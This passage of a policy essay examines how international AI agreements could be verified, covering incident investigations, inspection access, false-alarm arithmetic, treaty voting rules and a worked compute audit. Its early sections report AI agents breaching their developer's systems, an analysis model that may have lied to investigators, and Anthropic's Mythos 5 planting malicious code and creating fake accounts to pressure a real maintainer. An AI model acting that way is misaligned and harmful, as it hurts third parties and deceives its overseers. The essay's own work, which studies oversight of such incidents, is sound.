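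The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied. Rival governments would need an analysis tool that both had checked, or would have to limit inspections to records people could read.

### The price of voluntary access

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

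In return, METR could say whether the redactions mattered. The report opens with a statement that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar safeguard, since they must report how much access they received.

Voluntary access also gives investigators a reason to be careful about what they write. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggests that the law should require outside investigations of severe incidents. Compulsory access would make investigators less dependent on company goodwill, but it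 might make the company's staff less forthcoming.

Staff contact with METR later became part of a dispute. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. Whoever is right, an inspection agreement should specify what staff may tell inspectors.

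### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to investigate one of its own tests. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. The transcript alone could not show whether better evidence that they were real would have stopped it. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack. They simulated the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Even with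 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample.

Replays required the original transcript, the model's full reasoning and a working copy of the model, which METR did not have for the research model at OpenAI. An agreement that regulates what models can do should therefore require developers to preserve any model involved in an incident and its logs. Replays would be less useful under an agreement that limits only training runs, because they show how a model behaves, not how much computation was used to train it.

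The institute also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, which it could do only because it had kept them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. To protect sensitive information, the institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organization would see the unredacted transcripts of the incident and a larger group would see redacted ones. The institute also arranged for METR to review the case independently, a sensible precaution because the institute was investigating its own test.

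### Compelling a company and persuading a state

A treaty could adopt much of the EU's procedure, including its move from documents to the model itself and its duty to give reasons and set a deadline. METR's test for missing records would work just as well between governments.

The penalties would be much harder to transfer to a treaty. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it and restrict its sales, and the company can appeal to a court whose authority both accept. A treaty body can report a state's refusal, but other governments then have to agree on a response, and the penalty may not work, as happened when the OPCW suspended Syria's vote.

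Rival states would also need stronger protection for their secrets. A developer that gives the Commission its weights has to trust the officials and experts who handle them, and the Commission can stop the developer from recording what they do. Neither the United States nor China would probably accept those terms from inspectors who might work for the other. They would want to check everything the inspectors took away, as Cankaya's design allows.

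Governments can still use domestic law to support a treaty by requiring their companies to keep records and admit inspectors, as Britain and Australia did for chemical inspections. Such laws would do little about a secret government project, though, and the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

Even the European Commission's power over foreign companies depends partly on their governments. If the US government forbade an American developer to hand over its model's weights, the Commission could fine the developer and keep the model out of the European market, but it would not get the weights.

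## How much evidence is enough and who decides

The European Commission alone decides when it has enough evidence to examine a company's model. Rival governments would have to agree in advance on how much evidence is enough, and false alarms make that question harder than it seems.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 data centers, a number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and 1% of them cheat. An energy account flags 90% of the cheats but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest sites. It will therefore flag 90 cheats and 198 honest sites, so a flagged site has only a 31% chance of being guilty. In general,

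P = sc / [sc + f(1 − c)]

where c is the share of sites that cheat, s is the share of cheats that the indicator flags, and f is the share of honest sites that it flags by mistake.

A second indicator with the same error rates, such as an analysis of network traffic, helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the energy account. The two indicators would both flag 81 cheats and about four honest sites, so about 95% of the sites flagged twice would be cheats. But if inspectors acted only when both indicators flagged a site, 19 cheats would escape instead of 10.

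However, indicators often share causes of error. In a hot summer, a data center uses more power for cooling and also appears warmer in satellite images. If the satellite also flagged half of the honest sites that the energy account flagged, 99 honest sites would have two flags, compared with 81 cheats, so a site with two flags would have a 45% chance of being guilty. If the satellite always flagged the same sites as the energy account, it would add no information and the chance would stay at 31%. Reports from two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant have the same problem.

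The answer also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows, so two governments can reason correctly from the same single flag and reach different conclusions. A government that expected 10% of sites to cheat would put the chance that the flagged site is cheating at 83%, while one that expected 0.1% to cheat would put it at 4%.

Whether 31% is enough depends on what inspectors want to do next. A measure is worth using if the chance of guilt is greater than

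h / (h + b)

where h is the harm of using it on an honest site and b is the benefit of catching a cheat. A written question does little harm. If h is a fiftieth of b, a 2% chance of guilt justifies asking. If reading an honest laboratory's code does half as much harm as catching a cheat does good, inspectors need a 33% chance, and if the two are equal they need 50%. On these figures, one flag justifies a question but not quite a code review, and two independent flags easily justify both. Two flags with a shared cause leave room for argument. No instrument can measure h and b, and a government that mainly fears espionage will set them differently from one that mainly fears a surprise.

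### Five ways to decide

Existing treaties and proposals differ on who decides whether there is enough evidence. The table includes the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. It also includes the inspection quotas that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed before they signed a narrower ban in 1963.

| Rule | Example | What an inspection requires | Main weakness |
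| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote to stop | Chemical Weapons Convention | A state's request, unless 31 of 41 Council members vote against it within 12 hours | Some government has to make the accusation |
| Vote to approve | 1996 test ban treaty | A state's request and 30 of 51 Council votes within 96 hours | Abstaining has the same effect as voting no |
| Secretariat's decision | IAEA | A request from the agency | The state can refuse |
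| Fixed quota | Test ban talks, 1960–1963 | An inspection left in the quota | A cheat is safe once the quota runs out |
| Automatic trigger | Uppsala proposal, 2026 | A reading above an agreed level | A cheat can stay just below the level |

The two voting rules differ most when governments would rather not take sides. A Council member that stays away helps an inspection go ahead under the chemical treaty, but under the test ban treaty, 22 absences or abstentions are enough to prevent one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis of the test ban treaty's verification rules, negotiators called the disagreement over which rule to use the "red-light, green-light" dispute. Some states wanted inspections to be automatic unless the Council stopped them, while others wanted to require a vote in favor, in some cases by two thirds. They agreed to require 30 votes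 in favor.

Other parts of the test ban procedure would be more useful for AI. The Director-General immediately asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Council's 96-hour deadline keeps running in the meantime, so the state gains nothing by stalling. Once an inspection has begun, the team reports within 25 days and continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. But drilling for radioactive samples, the most intrusive step, requires a new majority vote in favor.

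A request must be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations or on information from national technical means. An informant's word alone apparently would not qualify. If an AI agreement copied that rule, it would exclude an engineer's tip that a training run had been mislabeled, which may be the only early evidence of the mislabeling.

When a secretariat decides whether the evidence is enough, as at the IAEA, no government has to accuse another, although North Korea still treated the agency's request as an enemy's accusation. The negotiators of the test ban treaty gave its secretariat less authority. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organization, staff report in numbers how well each event fits the criteria for screening out natural or non-nuclear causes, but they may not state any conclusion about whether a country has complied.

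Countries have usually preferred an international body for adversarial inspections. In Uppsala University's collection, challenge procedures make up about 43% of the mechanisms that such bodies carry out and about 5% of those that states carry out themselves. These figures describe what agreements provide for, not actual inspections. They also offer less support for a joint American-Chinese secretariat, because the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements.

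Voting doesn't work well between two parties either. If the accused state has a vote, it can block every inspection, and if it doesn't, the accuser always gets its inspection. A quota avoids this by giving each side a fixed number of inspections to use as it likes.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about such a quota for three years. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in response to an American suggestion of 20. In November 1961 it withdrew the proposal, saying that the West wanted to send in spies.

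Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again accepted inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on December 19, 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, thinking he was agreeing to an American figure. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department history, explains that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, informally and without an interpreter. The Soviets believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten.

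The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. On July 15, Khrushchev withdrew that offer, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed on August 5 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspections, and underground testing continued.

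Seven inspections a year would have deterred a series of secret tests much better than three, but neither number would have made a single test very risky unless inspectors could tell which events looked most suspicious. If the instruments recorded 50 suspicious events in a year (an invented figure) and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching a single secret test and seven would have a 14% chance. If five of the events were secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 28% and 55%.

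The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year. This limits harassment but, unlike a quota of this kind, doesn't guarantee either side an inspection.

### Letting the numbers decide

Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed automatic triggers in June 2026 because they think governments don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. In their plan, a monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and an unusual enough reading would open a challenge. They don't settle how to set the triggers.

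*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, offers some support for automatic triggers. It scores 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification, giving automatic inspections more credit than those a state can delay or reject. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, scored higher than the average agreement on high-risk weapons, partly because of its automatic triggers. The scores depend on the team's choice of weights and measure what treaties provide for, not how many cheats they catch. The team expects triggers and reporting rules to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems or training data.

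There are several good objections to a known trigger level besides the chance to stay below it. One is that frequent readings produce more false alarms. If 200 data centers each reported weekly, a 2% false-positive rate would produce about 208 false alarms a year. Raising the trigger to three standard errors would reduce that to about 14, but larger violations would then go undetected.

Someone also has to keep adjusting the trigger as new chips change what counts as normal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the parties could argue about the trigger as often as they would have argued about inspections. And a government can still refuse access when the request is automatic. Automatic triggers therefore suit written questions, where a mistake does little harm, much better than code reviews.

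### A ladder of evidence

Under both the chemical and test ban treaties, inspectors are to begin with the least intrusive methods. An AI agreement could make this more definite by specifying what evidence is needed for each step. The deadlines below are suggestions, except for the two days for a query, which match the test ban treaty's deadline for clarification. Since two rivals can't outvote each other, experts from other countries decide on the last two steps.

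| Step | Evidence needed | What inspectors examine | Who decides | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | A gap above the agreed level, or a tip with details to check | The operator's explanation and papers | Automatic, or the secretariat after a tip | 2 |
| Log audit | An explanation that fails or can't be checked | Logs for particular chips and weeks | Secretariat | 3 |
| Re-run of workloads | Logs that fit a forbidden run | Random slices of the recorded work | Secretariat, after telling both governments | 5 |
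| Code review | Mismatches that the operator can't explain | The code behind those slices | Goes ahead unless the panel stops it | 7 |
| Model testing on site | Signs of undeclared training | The weights, on the developer's premises | Panel has to approve | 7 |

In the earlier example, a data center's meters show 10 megawatts more than its declared work can explain. The secretariat sends a query. The operator's cooling records show that hot weather accounts for 3 megawatts. The operator attributes the other 7 to a large translation job, which it says kept the chips busier than its power estimates assumed. That could be true, but a training run would also keep the chips busy, so the secretariat asks for the logs.

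The logs match the cryptographic commitments that the operator filed every day, so nobody has altered them since. They list 140 jobs for one customer, each using 200 chips, that all started in the same hour and ran for 90 days. If each of these 28,000 chips drew about 0.2 kilowatts more than the operator had declared, the extra power and cooling would account for the missing 7 megawatts. But the logs are also consistent with the chips having worked together on a training run, in which case they would have performed almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the assumed threshold.

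The secretariat then picks 60 slices of the jobs' computing time at random and has them rerun in a secure evaluation environment, assuming engineers have built one by then. Fifty-eight match the operator's records exactly and two do not.

### Error or cheating

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. If the parties treat every technical fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but accepting every claim of malfunction makes cheating safer. If checks detect 95% of violations but a cheat can pass off four out of five detected violations as faults, each violation has only a 19% chance of being exposed as cheating.

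Rounding can also make honest re-runs fail, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order can depend on a server's load, software and chips. Over a whole training run, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), these small differences can add up to different weights. Inspectors can allow for them by accepting approximate matches, but they could then miss some cheating.

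Exact re-runs, like those Cankaya demonstrated for finished models, remove much of this ambiguity. *ReplayAudit* (2026) extends them to fine-tuning, the extra training of an existing model. In its tests, re-runs of 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights reproduced every step exactly. The method raised no false alarms on 15,000 honest records.

In another of its tests, a simulated cheat faked one of 20 units of work. A public source of random numbers selected three units for checking, including the fake, which the check caught. The selection was lucky, since three random picks out of 20 would include the fake only 15% of the time.

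Even zero false alarms in 15,000 checks is consistent with a true rate of about one in 5,000. At that rate, a data center with 300 checks a day would produce a false mismatch about every 17 days. The parties therefore need to test the system on honest work beforehand and agree how many unexplained mismatches they will tolerate. Cankaya also wants an agreed procedure that always attributes a mismatch to error or malice, but he leaves its design to others. Some mismatches probably can't be attributed, because an error caused by a cosmic ray can't be reproduced.

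In the invented case, chance is a poor explanation. If one honest check in 5,000 failed at random, a sample of 60 checks would contain two or more failures about once in 14,000 samples. The operator finds that both slices came from servers that had received a software update missing from its records. This explanation is easy to test. When the checks are repeated with the updated software, both slices match to the last digit, which would be almost impossible if the operator had made up the update.

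The secretariat then draws 60 new slices so that the result doesn't depend on the operator's explanation. All of them match. A forbidden run above the threshold would have needed at least a ninth of these chips' computing time, so the new sample had a better than 99.9% chance of including some of it. The re-runs also show that the translation job uses the extra power. These results remove the original reason for suspicion, though they don't rule out a small hidden workload.

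The inquiry ends there, in the operator's favor, and nobody has read the developer's code. The secretariat tells both governments that it found no violation, deletes its working data and corrects the power estimate so that the same job won't cause another alarm. It can reopen the case only with new evidence.

If the software update had not explained the mismatches, inspectors could have asked to read the code behind those two slices. If that code had trained a model, they could have asked the panel to approve tests of the resulting weights.

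### What a refusal proves

The operator or its government could also have refused at any step. How much a refusal proves depends on how often an honest party would refuse the same request. Suppose that after one flag there is a 31% chance that an operator is cheating. If half of cheats and 2% of honest operators would refuse to answer a simple query, a refusal raises that chance to 92%. If 80% of cheats and half of honest operators would refuse a code review, a refusal raises it only to 42%. Inspectors therefore learn more from a refusal if they begin with requests that honest operators have little reason to refuse.

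If an agreement makes refusal itself a violation, no one has to guess at the motives behind it. The IAEA's Board treated North Korea's refusal this way, and the United States took a similar approach under New START. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia refused to reschedule inspections after a pause during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the US State Department reported it as non-compliant in January 2023. The United States didn't have to show that Russia had too many warheads. But inspections didn't resume, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month.

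The test ban treaty's remedies also target the state. If a government ignores a request to correct a problem, the other members can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. Daley suggests enhancing inspections or suspending reciprocal market access. These measures could penalize refusal, but a training run could continue while governments debated them.

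Interim steps should therefore apply to the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data. With current methods, chips with slow connections could still run finished models but could not do large training runs. These limits would disrupt an honest operator much less than switching the chips off, the draft's stronger remedy. The draft also lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before inspectors enter. Unlike the chemical treaty's exit checks, these searches could catch an employee carrying model weights out on a drive, though not someone sending them over a network.

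An inquiry may also reach the last step without a clear answer. Baker and colleagues suggest temporarily increasing the rate of random checks, which is reasonable when the remaining suspicion is weak. Limits on the chips should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless inspectors find new evidence. Otherwise a government could slow a rival's laboratory just by keeping an inquiry open.

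### When a finding comes too late

A hidden run on 8,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days. If the secretariat balanced the energy account every week and noticed the gap on day 7, it could finish the re-runs by day 17, with more than half of the run still to go. All five steps would take until day 31. If the secretariat balanced the account only every quarter, the run could finish before anyone sent a query.

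A larger cluster, with as much computing power as Megaspeed's missing chips, would pass the threshold before the secretariat had finished the log audit. In such a case, the limits on data exchange should begin on the first day, before the parties investigate. The agreement should probably compensate honest operators for the several days of training they would lose.

As Daley warned, a finding comes too late once someone has trained and copied the model. The other government can still impose penalties or speed up its own program, but it can't reverse the violation. Copies of the weights could be in any number of places, and shutting down the data center that produced them wouldn't disable them.
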